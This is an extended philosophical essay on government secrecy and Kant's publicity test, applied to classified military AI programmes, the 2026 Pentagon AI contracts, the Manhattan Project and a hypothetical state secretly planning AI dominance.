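Ordinary secrecy is hardest to defend when an agency has to hide that a document exists. In American law, an agency's refusal to confirm or deny that a record exists is called a "Glomar response", after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine.

Suppose a journalist asks for all records of a programme to build AI that attacks a particular country's power grid. If the agency says "we have no such records" when it has none and "we can't comment" when it has some, foreign intelligence services will soon learn that the second answer means yes. So the agency has to refuse to comment in both cases. This refusal is itself a form of secrecy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a public rule for it. An agency that may legitimately withhold a document may also refuse to say whether the document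 exists, or why it is refusing, if saying so would defeat the purpose of withholding it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, publishing this rule would not defeat its purpose, and an ideal public would have no reason to reject it, as long as procedural checks are in place and people can openly discuss the legitimate grounds for secrecy. A further argument is that publication helps the agency, because a refusal to disclose information gives nothing away only if everyone knows the agency would also have refused with nothing to hide.

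Sagar is sceptical about rules of this kind. He agrees that giving reasons for a secret can damage it, but somebody has to estimate the damage, and the executive will claim that role. An executive that doesn't want to explain itself can say that explaining would do too much damage. If citizens insist, they may get reasons so general that they learn nothing. The journalist in the example has this problem, because she would get the same letter whether the agency was protecting a spy or a minister who had wasted a billion dollars. She has to rely on someone inside who can tell the difference, so the Stanford Encyclopedia's defence depends mostly on the procedural checks.

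The defence also justifies less secrecy than agencies might like. An agency can reasonably refuse to say whether it has a tool for attacking one country's grid, but it is much harder to defend refusing to say whether the government is seeking the power to dictate to every other state. Whether to seek that power is a policy question, and under Gutmann and Thompson's criterion citizens are entitled to decide it in advance. Kant's test generally leaves it unclear how broadly a rule can be worded before it stops excluding anything, but here the difference between a tool and a national aim is easy to see.

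### What the public rule must contain

None of these authors lists conditions for classified AI programmes. However, one can work out a list from what they say about secrecy in general, by asking what impartial people would reject if a government published it.

Citizens would refuse a rule that let officials conceal whatever they thought best, because it would let them hide any wrongdoing. The rule therefore has to state grounds for secrecy that are narrow enough to exclude some secrets. "To prevent an enemy from copying or disabling the system" is narrow enough, but "in the national interest" is too broad because officials generally believe that their own work serves it.

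Publishing the grounds for secrecy does little good if the only people applying them have something to hide. Sagar describes a cartoon from *The Washington Post* in which two officials who have botched a job wonder which secrecy stamp to put on the file. The public can't check such officials without ending the secret, so somebody has to see the secrets on its behalf. Pozen argues that the variety of these people matters more than their number. If only the CIA's leaders and a few people in the White House know of a plan to assassinate a foreign prime minister, they are likely to think alike. If they have to tell a few lawyers at the Justice Department, whose main job is to enforce the law, the plan may well be dropped.

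The rule also needs time limits, or Time Three never arrives. These are harder to set for AI than for most military technology. A design may lose its value to a thief within a few years, as better models replace it, while the decisions officials made with the model could matter for decades. A rule that opened every file after twenty-five years would protect the design for too long and reveal the decisions too late.

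Review after the event also assumes that the public can still act on what it learns. If a classified programme could make the people who run it impossible to remove, as Harris and Harris fear, no date of declassification would be early enough. Pozen compares authorising deep secrecy to voting to give up the right to vote, and the comparison fits such a programme even if its existence is public. The defence of classified work therefore covers only programmes whose results citizens could later reverse.

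Finally, the government has to admit that it keeps secrets of this kind. Pozen notes that freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits depend on somebody knowing enough to file them. He recommends that Congress make the executive disclose its "second-order" choices, meaning the types of activity it has undertaken, its reasons, its procedures and the legal authority it claims. The specific content could stay secret, or go only to members of Congress. Sweden's agencies go further and keep an official register of their documents, so that outsiders can see what exists even when they can't read it. An agency could follow this model for AI by announcing that it adapts commercial models for intelligence analysis, under a named statute and with review by a named committee. The announcement would be of little use to an enemy.

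### Classified AI work in the United States

The US Department of Defense, which also calls itself the War Department, announced on 1 May 2026 that leading AI companies would put their systems on its classified networks. The first reports, including Guldogan (2026), listed SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* adds an eighth company, Oracle. The systems will run on networks at two security levels, the lower of which holds information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026). The department says it wants the systems to combine data, improve commanders' understanding of a situation and help them make decisions.

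This is a good deal of openness by the standard of most military secrets. Anyone can find out which companies are involved, which networks they will use and what the work is broadly for. The public can also follow changes of supplier. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that officials had given new details of the move and of early uses of frontier models tuned for the military. So the department meets the condition of admitting that such secrets exist, at least for the programmes it has announced, though outsiders cannot tell whether there are others.

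The grounds and limits are less clear. Federal News Network reported that it was unclear how the department would use the tools. Noury (2026) reported in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* that the department did not immediately answer a question about what the contracts cost. The main published limit is that the use must be lawful. The department's phrase is "lawful operational use", and Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks* cites a report that Google's terms allow "any lawful government purpose".

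Everybody can read a rule that allows "any lawful purpose", but they cannot tell what it allows without knowing how the government interprets the law. Pozen recounts that in August 2002, government lawyers advised that the federal statute against torture did not restrain the president in wartime, and that the public learned this only when somebody leaked the memo in 2004. For nearly two years, officials could have sincerely said that they were interrogating prisoners lawfully while acting on a rule that no citizen could read. If lawyers reach a similarly surprising view about AI and keep it secret, the public will know the phrase "any lawful purpose" but not the rule that officials are following. Pozen suggests reporting requirements for legal interpretations as well as for actions, which would solve most of this problem.

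The public already knows of two uses where the interpretation matters a great deal, because a company objected to them. Noury reports that Anthropic refused to give the department unrestricted access to its models for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March 2026 the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, the first time it had done this to an American firm, and Anthropic went to court. Citizens learned more about where the limits might lie from the dispute than from the word "lawful". This supports Sagar's conclusion that democracies depend heavily on private institutions and personal virtue to catch abuses of secrecy, usually through leaks, though here the information came from a contractor's public dispute. That is somewhat worrying, since other companies accepted the terms, and a rule is not very good if it informs citizens only when a contractor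 objects.

Congress is the natural body to see the secrets on the public's behalf. American law already requires the president to report covert action to Congress, meaning operations abroad in which the government intends to hide its role. If the president decides that extraordinary circumstances require it, he may limit the report to the "Gang of Eight", the leaders of the House, the Senate and their two intelligence committees. These rules cover only some classified AI work. Secretly using a model to break into a rival's data centre might be covert action, but using one to summarise intercepted messages is not, and neither is training a more powerful model in a secure building.

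Even where the rules apply, they have not always achieved much. Pozen reports that the Bush administration never told most members of Congress about its interrogation methods or its surveillance programme, and that it often gave sensitive briefings only to the Gang of Eight and forbade them to share what they heard with other members or with staff who had security clearances. The briefings led to little resistance at the time. AI would weaken this arrangement further. Eight politicians might be able to judge an assassination plot without help, but they could hardly judge a claim that a model is safe to use for choosing targets unless someone with technical knowledge examined the tests for them.

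Some members of Congress are already dissatisfied. In her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), written two months after the announcement, Senator Warren raised the possibility of misuse and questioned whether the department was telling Congress and the public how it uses these tools at all. Her letter is evidence that at least one elected overseer did not think she could see enough, but it doesn't show that the intelligence committees were equally uninformed, since they may receive briefings that other members don't.

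### When classification outgrows its grounds

The obvious objection is that officials classify far more than the published grounds allow. If so, defending the written rule does little to justify classified programmes as governments actually run them.

Sagar points out that the number of secrets a government keeps, which opponents of secrecy often cite, proves little. American agencies reported 23,421,098 classification activities in the 2008 fiscal year, breaking the previous year's record. There might simply have been many things worth protecting, and outsiders can't tell without reading the files. Likewise, if the department classifies ten times as many documents next year because it has started using AI on classified networks, the increase may involve no abuse.

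Better evidence comes from cases where officials eventually gave up a secret they had called essential. For half a century, American intelligence agencies refused to publish even general information about their budgets because, they said, it would expose their sources and methods. William Colby, a former director of central intelligence, told Congress that publishing a single figure would start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, and that the debate would soon reach the details. The government began publishing the total in 2007, and the agencies have still kept their sources and methods secret. Debating changes in spending is also a large part of a legislature's job, so Colby's argument came close to treating ordinary accountability as a security risk.

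In a memo described in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), the Pentagon says that outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information cause "dysfunction" that endangers its mission. This admission is useful because the department has no reason to exaggerate its critics' case. The department does not say that officials hide wrongdoing, and it may dislike the old procedures simply because they are slow. But if the procedures for declassifying are out of date, we should not have much confidence that time limits on AI secrets will work.

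The department's remedy is a pilot programme that uses AI to help manage classification. The AI might make reviewing old files cheap, which would help a great deal with time limits. But it might also learn to overclassify from past decisions, and do so faster.

A defender of the rule can answer the objection by looking at the maxim of the official who abuses the rule. He is acting on something like "I will call this a security matter so that nobody finds out I botched it," rather than "I will conceal what would help an enemy attack us." He couldn't announce his maxim without losing the protection of classification, and everyone else, including colleagues who follow the rule, would have good reason to object. So the abuse fails Kant's test without discrediting the rule.

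This answer works for occasional abuse, but it is less convincing if abuse is routine and the people who maintain the system know it. Their maxim is then closer to "We will keep a rule that sounds reasonable and leave the checks too weak to enforce it" than to the published rule, and they could not publish that maxim either. The defence of classified AI programmes therefore depends on how well the checks work, which is hard to establish from outside.

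Shallow secrecy isn't enough to make a classified AI programme just. The legal scholar Jenny-Brooke Condon points out that shallow secrets can conceal illegal or possibly illegal conduct. People can know that a classified AI programme exists without knowing that it is breaking the law. Stricter disclosure rules may also lead officials to hide things more thoroughly. Pozen thinks they may resort to deep secrecy to escape requests for documents, and the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions officials who stop writing things down. These are reasons to give overseers direct access to the systems and the people who run them, because an inspector who can only request documents will see only what officials chose to write down.

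## The case that necessity or good results can justify secrecy the test forbids

A government that hides only the details of its AI work can argue that it passes Kant's test. Some defenders of secrecy don't think a government has to pass. They accept that it must sometimes hide what it is doing altogether, and that publishing a principle permitting this would wreck the plan and alarm everybody. They think the secrecy may still be right because it will do enough good or prevent a bad enough disaster.

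### Sidgwick's esoteric morality

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave one of the strongest defences of this view in *The Methods of Ethics*. As a utilitarian, he held that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone.

He thought that most exceptions to moral rules raise no problem about publicity. Suppose somebody asks how you voted in a secret ballot and you lie, because they have no business knowing and because general distrust of such answers only helps to keep ballots secret. These reasons hold for every voter, so you have found a more complicated rule about lying that you would be happy for everyone to follow.

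The harder case is an act that does good only while few people do it. A single traveller may cross a weak bridge that would break under a marching army. Kant's categorical imperative seems to forbid this reasoning. Sidgwick's answer was to include the rarity in the maxim, so that the agent acts on "I will do this, believing that few others will." A person may then choose celibacy, even though universal celibacy would be the greatest of crimes from a utilitarian point of view.

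People can safely know that celibacy is permissible, because the knowledge doesn't weaken their desire to marry. But people are honest largely because they are convinced that lying is wrong, and that conviction would weaken if they learned that some lies were legitimate. A useful lie could therefore become harmful once the liar defended it in public. Sidgwick concluded that it may sometimes be right to do in secret what would be wrong "in the face of the world". He published this conclusion, as Kant had published his secret article, but thought the belief "should itself be kept comparatively secret", because people who believed that secrecy could make an act right would hide more of their wrongdoing.

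The philosopher Bernard Williams condemned this doctrine as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor. Luban, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that is too mild. He calls it "conspiratorial utilitarianism" because Sidgwick wants the many not to believe in utilitarianism and also not to know that an enlightened few have suppressed it. A utilitarian can reply that an ugly name doesn't show that the practice does harm. But Luban has identified a real danger, because if the few miscalculate or use the doctrine as an excuse, nobody else knows enough to correct them.

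De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to admit that secrecy can sometimes make an act right. According to *Publicity in morality*, they also accept that there are strong consequentialist reasons to avoid esoteric morality in most circumstances.

Sidgwick thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that breaking a generally useful rule would do no harm on the whole, and he warned that concealment damages the person's own habits of truthfulness. He also noticed that when a profession relaxes a moral rule for itself, it usually does so for its members' convenience rather than the community's good.

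These limits make his argument a poor defence of a secret bid for AI dominance. A government might reason that the world would be best off if one careful state made such a bid while everyone went on believing that such bids were wrong. This reasoning works only if the government has grounds to think its conduct will remain an exception. Aschenbrenner and Harris and Harris both describe a race in which China is a serious contender, and officials in Beijing can reason the same way about their own state. If both governments act on this reasoning, neither is the exception it requires.

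Sidgwick's treatment of rebellion is more persuasive than Kant's. He observes that most people think rebellion is sometimes morally necessary, but also think the authorities should always resist it and severely punish the leaders when it fails, because otherwise people would rebel without good cause. So it may be best for a rebel to act and for others to condemn him. This explains how a person could do right on a principle that he would not want his society to adopt, which Kant's test rules out. The drawback is that society would have to condemn people for doing what they should have done.

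### Survival and the Manhattan Project

Officials who keep secrets usually say that the state's survival depends on secrecy, and they rarely appeal to the general happiness. Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the survival argument in *Necessary Secrets* (2010). *Secrecy, Transparency, and National Security* (Friedman and Hansen 2012) quotes him as calling secrecy "an essential prerequisite of self-governance" and saying that, in foreign policy and war, it is often a matter of survival.

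Schoenfeld applies this to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons during the Second World War. As Mokrosinska (2022) summarises his argument in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, self-preservation is a democracy's most fundamental business, and people considered the project necessary to preserve American democracy, so its benefits made up for denying citizens any say in it. She points out that this revives the old doctrine of reason of state, under which a ruler may break moral and legal rules to save the state. Schoenfeld adds the idea that survival is a democratic good, which lets him weigh it against accountability.

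The project's leaders kept the secret from the public and from many of the people working on the bomb, who did not know what they were making. The Federation of American Scientists' *Bomb Power* (2010) quotes the historian Garry Wills as saying that the project was "secretly funded at the behest of the President". Most of Congress did not know about it, but a few members found out. A post on the newsletter PostModernConservative, drawing on Philip Wallach's book *Why Congress* (2023), recounts how the investigating committee led by Harry Truman discovered the project by accident and kept quiet. Wallach and one of the congressmen involved consider this among the finest moments of Congress. Their pride is understandable, but the committee's silence also kept other members ignorant.

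The Soviet Union knew more about the Manhattan Project than most of Congress did. *The Perils of Keeping Secrets*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a history by Moynihan that pays particular attention to Soviet espionage during the project, which US Army intelligence documented in the VENONA files. This weakens the claim that the government had to keep Congress ignorant in order to keep foreign powers ignorant. It doesn't refute Schoenfeld, because the Soviet Union was then an ally and Americans feared a German bomb.

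The lawyer Frederick Schwarz argues that strict secrecy also slowed the Manhattan Project and possibly prolonged the war. *American Declassified*, a Wall Street Journal review of his book, is generally sympathetic to secrecy, but the reviewer agrees with him on this point. Schwarz also thinks secrecy prevented officials from properly debating whether to bomb Hiroshima, but he concedes that the subject was too sensitive to make public. The reviewer reasonably asks how anyone could have debated the target in Congress or the newspapers.

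Much of the Manhattan Project's secrecy might have passed Kant's test. A government at war could announce, "We will hide our new weapons from the enemy until we use them," and few of its citizens would object. But spending large sums without the legislature knowing what the money was for looks indefensible under any public rule. The project supports Schoenfeld's case against the test only if hiding the spending's purpose from Congress was necessary. There is some evidence that it wasn't, because there were congressmen who found out and kept the secret.

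### The argument that the free world must win

Advocates of an American lead in AI make a similar appeal to survival. Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter of *Situational Awareness* to it, titled "The Free World Must Prevail". In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he predicts that armed forces without superintelligence would become "hopelessly outclassed" within years, and that even nuclear weapons would not protect a state from a rival that had it. He calls China a formidable adversary with a clear path to putting up a serious fight. According to a *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he thinks that if China built superintelligence first, a stable totalitarian regime might rule the world. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) quotes him telling an interviewer that the question is "whether liberal democracy survives".

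Amodei hopes that democracies will become too strong for autocracies to conquer or sabotage, and that this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment the Cold War ended in democracies' favour.

Neither man asks for a secret bid. Aschenbrenner wants much stricter protection for model weights and research methods, which a public rule could allow. To defend hidden aims, someone would have to add to Aschenbrenner's argument the claim that, if losing the race means permanent tyranny, a democracy may conceal even its purpose when openness would make it lose.

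The comparison with the Manhattan Project is weaker than it looks. The United States was at war when it built the bomb, whereas the states competing over AI are at peace, and how they describe the competition affects how dangerous it becomes. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that talk of national survival encourages governments to take extraordinary measures, which makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. This criticism has some force, although a rival that was already racing would not stop because Americans chose milder words.

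### Duties that hold up to a threshold

People can take survival seriously without being utilitarians. Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. Many of them are threshold deontologists, who let consequences decide once the harm from keeping a duty reaches a certain level.

Suppose the threshold for lying is a thousand lives, an artificially exact figure. If telling the truth would lead to nine hundred deaths, a threshold deontologist tells the truth, whereas a utilitarian would probably lie to save even one life. If it would lead to a thousand deaths, the threshold deontologist lies too. On this view, citizens have a right to know what government officials do. Officials must respect that right even when openness causes serious harm, but they may override it to prevent a catastrophe such as conquest. Mokrosinska reports that most contemporary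 deontologists accept some view of this kind.

The legal scholars Alon Harel and Assaf Sharon find it incoherent to say that a duty can be overridden once the stakes are high enough. They ask why consequences should determine whether an act is right when the stakes are large if they do not when the stakes are small. One can answer that a duty may be very strong without being infinitely strong. That seems right to me as a description of how most people think, but it does not help officials find the threshold.

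Mokrosinska's own objection, stated most briefly in the Blog of the APA's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), is that the threshold can keep falling. Suppose we agree that officials may break a principle once a threat is serious enough, and then a threat arises that nobody foresaw when we set the threshold. Officials have to reconsider it, and they may conclude that they can't deal with the new threat unless they lower it. The next threat gives them the same reason to lower it again. Eventually the principle no longer constrains them.

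The legal scholar Mark Tushnet describes the same problem in emergency law. If a legislature lists the emergencies that justify suspending the law, the government can claim that a new emergency is so pressing that it must suspend the list.

There is evidence that this happens. The British government used a veto that the law reserves for exceptional circumstances when it refused to release the Cabinet minutes on the invasion of Iraq. The Information Commissioner observed that requests for important minutes would always look like exceptional cases. France gave its police emergency powers after the Paris attacks of 2015, and within weeks was using them to put climate activists under house arrest. Friedman and Hansen describe how Schoenfeld extends his own argument from wartime bombs to the Bush administration's secret domestic surveillance, even though they see no threat to the nation's existence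 by 2005, when the *New York Times* revealed the programme.

The secrecy around the bomb also outlasted its original justification. According to a review in Science for the People, officials first defended it as necessary to keep Nazi Germany from producing a nuclear weapon. Germany surrendered before the United States had tested its own bomb, but the secrecy continued. Scholars in RJISSF's *Roundtable 15-11* regard the bomb project as fundamental to the bureaucratic system of secrecy that followed, though they trace modern controls on scientific secrets back to the eighteenth century.

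These cases don't prove that every threshold must move. Self-defence law also has vague limits, but courts can enforce them because they examine the facts of each case afterwards. Officials who plead necessity in secret usually judge their own case, and the public cannot see whether the threat was as serious as they claimed. AI makes this worse because the threat is a rival's possible lead. If a lead of months could be decisive, a government can declare an emergency whenever it is unsure how its progress compares with its rival's, which may be most of the time.

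### Justified beforehand or vindicated afterwards

Mokrosinska does not conclude that a state must always keep to its principles and accept destruction. She borrows the philosopher David Owen's distinction between justified and vindicated acts. An act is justified if the agent can give sufficient reasons for it in advance, independently of how it turns out. An act is vindicated if no such reasons were available, but afterwards, all things considered, there is no reason to regret it despite its moral cost. A vindicated act is still morally wrong. People often see leaders who act immorally in a crisis this way, and are glad of what they did while still thinking it wrong.

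On this view, necessity never gives officials the authority to keep a secret, because authority depends on reasons they can state beforehand. If they keep it anyway, they act outside their authority and must hope the community will forgive them. Harel and Sharon suggest that courts could use pardons or decline to prosecute. Others would leave the judgment to the public.

One objection is that an official has to recognise an exceptional case before acting on it, and so needs a rule for identifying one. Harel and Sharon reply that exceptions covered by a rule would no longer be exceptions, and that a rule for applying rules would need a further rule, without end. Their reply is not fully convincing because, as Sidgwick pointed out, a reason that supports an exception in one case supports it in all similar cases. If an official was right to hide a project in 1942, another official would be right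 to hide a relevantly similar one today, even if no one has written this down.

Vindication has a more practical weakness as a defence of a secret AI bid. It depends on a community that can look back and judge freely, and a successful bid could end that freedom, just as it could make later review of a classified programme useless. It is also unclear whose regret counts. Mokrosinska refers to the political community, which for the Manhattan Project would mean Americans and not the people of Hiroshima. A state that imposed its terms on the whole world would have to answer to the whole world, so its own voters' gratitude would do little to justify its secrecy.

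### Kant's ranking of duties

Kant anticipated the appeal to good results. Near the end of Appendix II he says that love of mankind and respect for people's rights are both duties, but that the first is conditional and the second unconditional. A person must therefore make sure he has not violated anyone's rights before he enjoys the feeling of doing good. This ranking rules out any threshold of benefit above which wronging someone becomes permissible.

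Kant also explains why politicians prefer to talk about benevolence. This lets them hand people's rights over to their rulers while claiming to act for the people's good. Respecting those rights would require politics to submit to them, so politicians pretend that all duties are kinds of benevolence. He thinks this pretence helps them excuse taking over a small state as a trifle compared with the good of the world.

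Aschenbrenner's offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence is open to Kant's complaint that a gift cannot replace a right. Uruguay might receive excellent medicines from the winner of the race to build it and still have no say in the terms.

Kant makes no exception for a state's survival. In one example, a state has promised another state aid or territory, then finds that it must break the promise to survive. The ruler argues that he made the promise as a sovereign, who answers to nobody, but must break it as the state's highest official, who has to protect the state. Kant replies that if a ruler published this maxim, other states would avoid alliances with him or unite against him, so the maxim must be unjust.

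A defender of necessity can answer that survival is a matter of right, not benevolence, because citizens have a right to their government's protection. Kant says that a ruler too weak to protect his subjects has no right to command them. If a totalitarian state is about to take away those citizens' rights, the government faces a conflict between rights, which Kant's ranking of right over benevolence does not resolve. This is a good answer, but a duty to protect one's own citizens doesn't normally include permission to wrong third parties, just as a guardian may not rob the neighbours to provide for a child.

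The defender could then reject the claim that duties of right are unconditional. Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, and few people agree. If hiding a project were the only way to prevent a permanent world tyranny, a state that refused to hide it would avoid the wrong of secrecy, but everybody, including the citizens of Uruguay, would lose their rights.

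This is the best case for necessity, but it applies to fewer bids than its defenders would like. It holds only if tyranny is very likely, openness would bring it about, and the bidder means only to prevent it. A state in that position could adopt the maxim "We will hide our work until we can stop anyone from ruling the world, and then we will put it under common control." Most other states would have reason to accept that maxim if they believed it, so the bid might not fail Kant's test. A state that means to keep its advantage and dictate terms cannot use this argument, because it would ask other states to accept one unchosen ruler in place of another.

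## What it proves that disclosure would defeat a plan

A state that wants to prevent a world tyranny and a state that wants to impose one could describe their secret AI programmes in the same reassuring words. Whether either programme passes Kant's test therefore depends on how we word its maxim. It also depends on what we may infer if disclosure would defeat the plan, because people block plans for bad reasons as well as good ones. The verdict on ordinary security secrecy depends mostly on these two questions.

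### One programme in four wordings

In a hypothetical country called Arden, the defence ministry is about to train a large AI model in a disused salt mine. The ministry wants the model to find faults in the software of enemy missiles, so that Arden can stop an attack. It hides the details under a published secrecy law, and a review committee checks its decisions. The president hasn't told the committee that she also plans to use the finished model to disable neighbouring countries' weapons whenever she likes, and then tell those countries how to run their affairs.

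An official could state the programme's maxim in at least four ways:

- The dated wording: "We will train this model in the salt mine, starting on 3 March."
- The domination wording: "We will secretly build a system that lets us dictate terms to other states."
- The rule wording: "We will keep the details of our defences secret, under a published law and with independent review."
- The blanket wording: "We will do whatever our security requires."

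Each of them is accurate as far as it goes.

Suppose Arden publishes the dated wording. A hostile neighbour could then send saboteurs to the mine, bribe an engineer or cut the power line. Training a large model takes weeks or months, so the ministry couldn't easily avoid an attack, and disclosure might well defeat the plan. But that doesn't show whether the plan is just, since a team training a model to forecast floods would be equally vulnerable if somebody wanted to stop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example, a weapons store whose location a state conceals in peacetime, and points out that Kant never suggests ruling out all secret actions.

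The domination wording fails the publicity test because of the word "secretly", as Arden can't announce the plan and still carry it out in secret. That is a poor reason to condemn it, because plans for a surprise party fail in the same way. Without that word, the maxim still fails for a better reason, which is that Arden's neighbours don't want Arden to rule them and would unite, withhold parts or sabotage the mine.

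The rule wording passes the publicity test, for the reasons that favour secret acts under a public rule. But the president could sincerely publish it while planning to dictate to her neighbours, because it leaves out what she wants the system for.

The blanket wording passes Kant's test most easily, because it has almost no content. Any government might say the same, and the neighbours would learn nothing they could act on, so the ministry doesn't have to hide it. Impartial people would probably refuse to give officials such a broad licence, but their refusal wouldn't defeat the ministry's purpose, and Kant's test rules out only maxims that an agent has to hide.

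Kant said that passing the test proves nothing, so this result doesn't count against his own view, but it defeats a stronger interpretation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Publicity*, Davis took passing the test to be necessary and sufficient for a maxim to be right. On his reading, Arden could show that it was right to do whatever its security required just by saying so in public. Davis's complaint that Kant's principle permits extreme secrecy is also easier to understand if officials may choose their own wording.

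### How far a maxim can be reworded

The more specifically we word a maxim, the more likely publishing it is to defeat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Luban, concludes that the test can forbid too much or too little. It would forbid most police work if we had to word every maxim very specifically, and hardly anything if we could word every maxim as generally as we liked.

The domination wording and the rule wording are about equally general, since neither mentions a mine or a date, yet the first fails and the second passes. The result also depends on which facts the official leaves out. Replacing the dated wording with the rule wording drops the site and the starting date, which are useful mainly to a saboteur. Replacing the domination wording with the blanket wording drops the plan to rule the neighbours, which is what they would object to. So a fair wording can omit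 what only an attacker needs, but not what the people affected would complain about. This standard is sensible, but applying it requires deciding who counts as an attacker.

Some of the Stanford Encyclopedia's rewordings are generous. In one of Luban's examples, the courts' true goal is peace, but people accept their decisions more readily if they believe the goal is justice. Judges who announced this would undermine the peace they seek. The Stanford Encyclopedia proposes a more general maxim, that if the best way to pursue one legitimate goal is to let people think you are pursuing another legitimate one, you should let them think so. It claims that publishing this maxim would not be self-defeating.

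That is doubtful, because a litigant who had read the maxim would wonder which goal the judge was pursuing in her case. We would also have to answer most of our original question before we could apply the word "legitimate". Arden's president could cite the same maxim to justify telling her neighbours that the salt mine was a medical laboratory, provided she thought it legitimate to rule them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia also gives a wording under which Sidgwick's esoteric morality could pass the publicity test. Nobody could submit to the public the doctrine that some moral principles should stay secret, however generally they worded it, because the doctrine is about secrecy. But a utilitarian could submit the maxim that "any means should be deemed appropriate if they serve the utilitarian ideal". An ideal public would probably not reject this unanimously, since it should find utilitarianism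 at least plausible. The maxim then permits the concealment without mentioning it, much as Arden's blanket wording permits the president's plan.

In Appendix II, Kant complains that politicians write treaties in terms they can later interpret to their own advantage, and he compares this to the mental reservations of Jesuit casuistry. He would surely have called the blanket wording a trick. But his formula has no rule against it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reasonably asks how important the test can be if nothing fixes the level of generality.

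### Two ways to fix the wording

One remedy, suggested by the definition of a maxim, is to test only the principle the agent really acts on. We can look for that principle by asking what would make the agent change course. If the salt mine floods and the ministry moves the computers to a quarry and starts in June instead, the site and the date were never part of its principle. Now suppose the engineers report that the model will stop missiles aimed at Arden but will never be able to disable the neighbours' weapons at will. If the president cancels the programme, dictating terms was part of her principle. If she willingly continues, she was probably acting on a principle of defence, whatever else she hoped for.

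The same method rules out the blanket wording "whatever our security requires", because that wording doesn't explain why the ministry is training a model instead of hiring more border guards. Officials may believe it, but they need a more specific principle to choose a salt mine.

It can be hard to tell which maxim to test, because people in a government may support the same programme for different reasons. The president may want to rule the neighbours, while the engineers want to protect their families and the finance minister wants jobs in a mining district. It seems best to consider the aim of whoever could cancel the programme, because the others' aims don't decide whether it goes ahead. That works if the president decides alone. If she needs the finance minister's vote, the programme may have no single maxim. One would then have to ask whether he would still support it if he knew what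 she wanted.

A worse difficulty is that the president is a biased judge of her own principles. She may sincerely believe that she would have settled for defence. Overseers could partly check this by reading the papers on the options her officials considered. If the ministry turned down a cheaper system that would have protected the cities just as well, overseers should ask what the more expensive one was for. They wouldn't need to know her private motives, which Kant's test doesn't cover. She may want a monument to herself, but that explains why she cares about the programme and isn't the end the programme serves.

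Another remedy is to require that the wording include both the end and the reason for secrecy. This comes close to Luban's harder test, which also exposes the agent's reason. A ministry that only wanted defence would have to say something like, "We are building a model to stop missiles, and we will hide where and when we train it because an enemy who knew could destroy it," which it could publish. Arden's president would have to say, "We are building a model to rule our neighbours, and we will hide its purpose because they would stop us if they knew." The blanket wording doesn't meet the requirement.

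Governments often have several reasons for keeping one secret. Arden may hide the mine's electricity bill because an enemy could use it to estimate the size of the model, and also because parliament would cut the funding if it saw the bill. An honest statement of its reasons would include both, and Arden could not publish the second without losing its funding. A government worried only about enemies could show the bill to a few members of parliament in confidence, so if Arden refuses to do even that, it is probably hiding the bill from parliament.

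Sometimes officials can't explain why a plan must be secret without giving away the secret. Chinen's *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* describes the resulting quandary for citizens, who cannot evaluate some policies because evaluating them would defeat them. Officials can still use the stricter wording, since the test is hypothetical and they can run it in private, but citizens must trust that they have done so.

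Luban would not let officials use this as a general excuse. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he considers a policy of concealing the public justifications for secrecy, and says that the idea of publicly justifying such a policy "has no real-world plausibility at all". Officials who followed such a policy would be hiding that they had given themselves permission to keep secrets.

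The two remedies deal with the dated wording and the blanket wording, and they remove much, but not all, of the freedom to choose a convenient description. A system strong enough to protect Arden from every possible attack might also be strong enough to dictate to everyone. A different president might want the protection and not know what she would do with the power to dictate. Her most honest maxim would be "We will make ourselves safe from everybody, and decide later what to do with the power this gives us". Her neighbours might reasonably resist that too, though she has no plan to wrong them.

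### The announced police raid

Even with the right wording, we still need to know why it matters that publication would defeat the maxim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard counterexample. A state fighting a local mafia announces that it will carry out a special operation on a given day. The mafiosi all hide that day, and the operation is useless. Ideal, rational observers would not conclude from this that the police had planned something unjust.

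A defender of Kant can reply that the police have worded their maxim too specifically. They could publish the principle that they raid criminals without warning, and the raids would still work. This is right about the raid, but suppose the police instead plan to recruit informers among the mafia's drivers, a possibility the bosses have never considered. The police publish only a general principle that includes its purpose and the reason for secrecy: "To gather evidence, we recruit informers in criminal gangs, and we keep their names secret because the gangs would kill them." The bosses sack their drivers and stop talking in cars. Publication has defeated a well-worded maxim that is not unjust.

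Luban credits Singer with the question of why a maxim should be morally objectionable just because it would defeat itself if published. Kant doesn't answer, because he thinks his principle is as certain as an axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares him with contractualists, who think that justice depends on what people would agree to in a fair situation. They need to explain why hypothetical agreements matter, and Kant likewise needs to explain why defeat does. The comparison is a little unfair to Kant, who does say that the opposition is due to the injustice with which the maxim threatens everyone. But this explains why universal opposition would be a sign of injustice, not why defeat would be one when the opposition comes from a few gangsters.

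One could therefore take Kant's word "universal" literally, so that a plan fails the test only if disclosure would both defeat it and provoke universal opposition. The raid on the mafia then passes, because the shopkeepers who pay the mafia protection money would welcome it.

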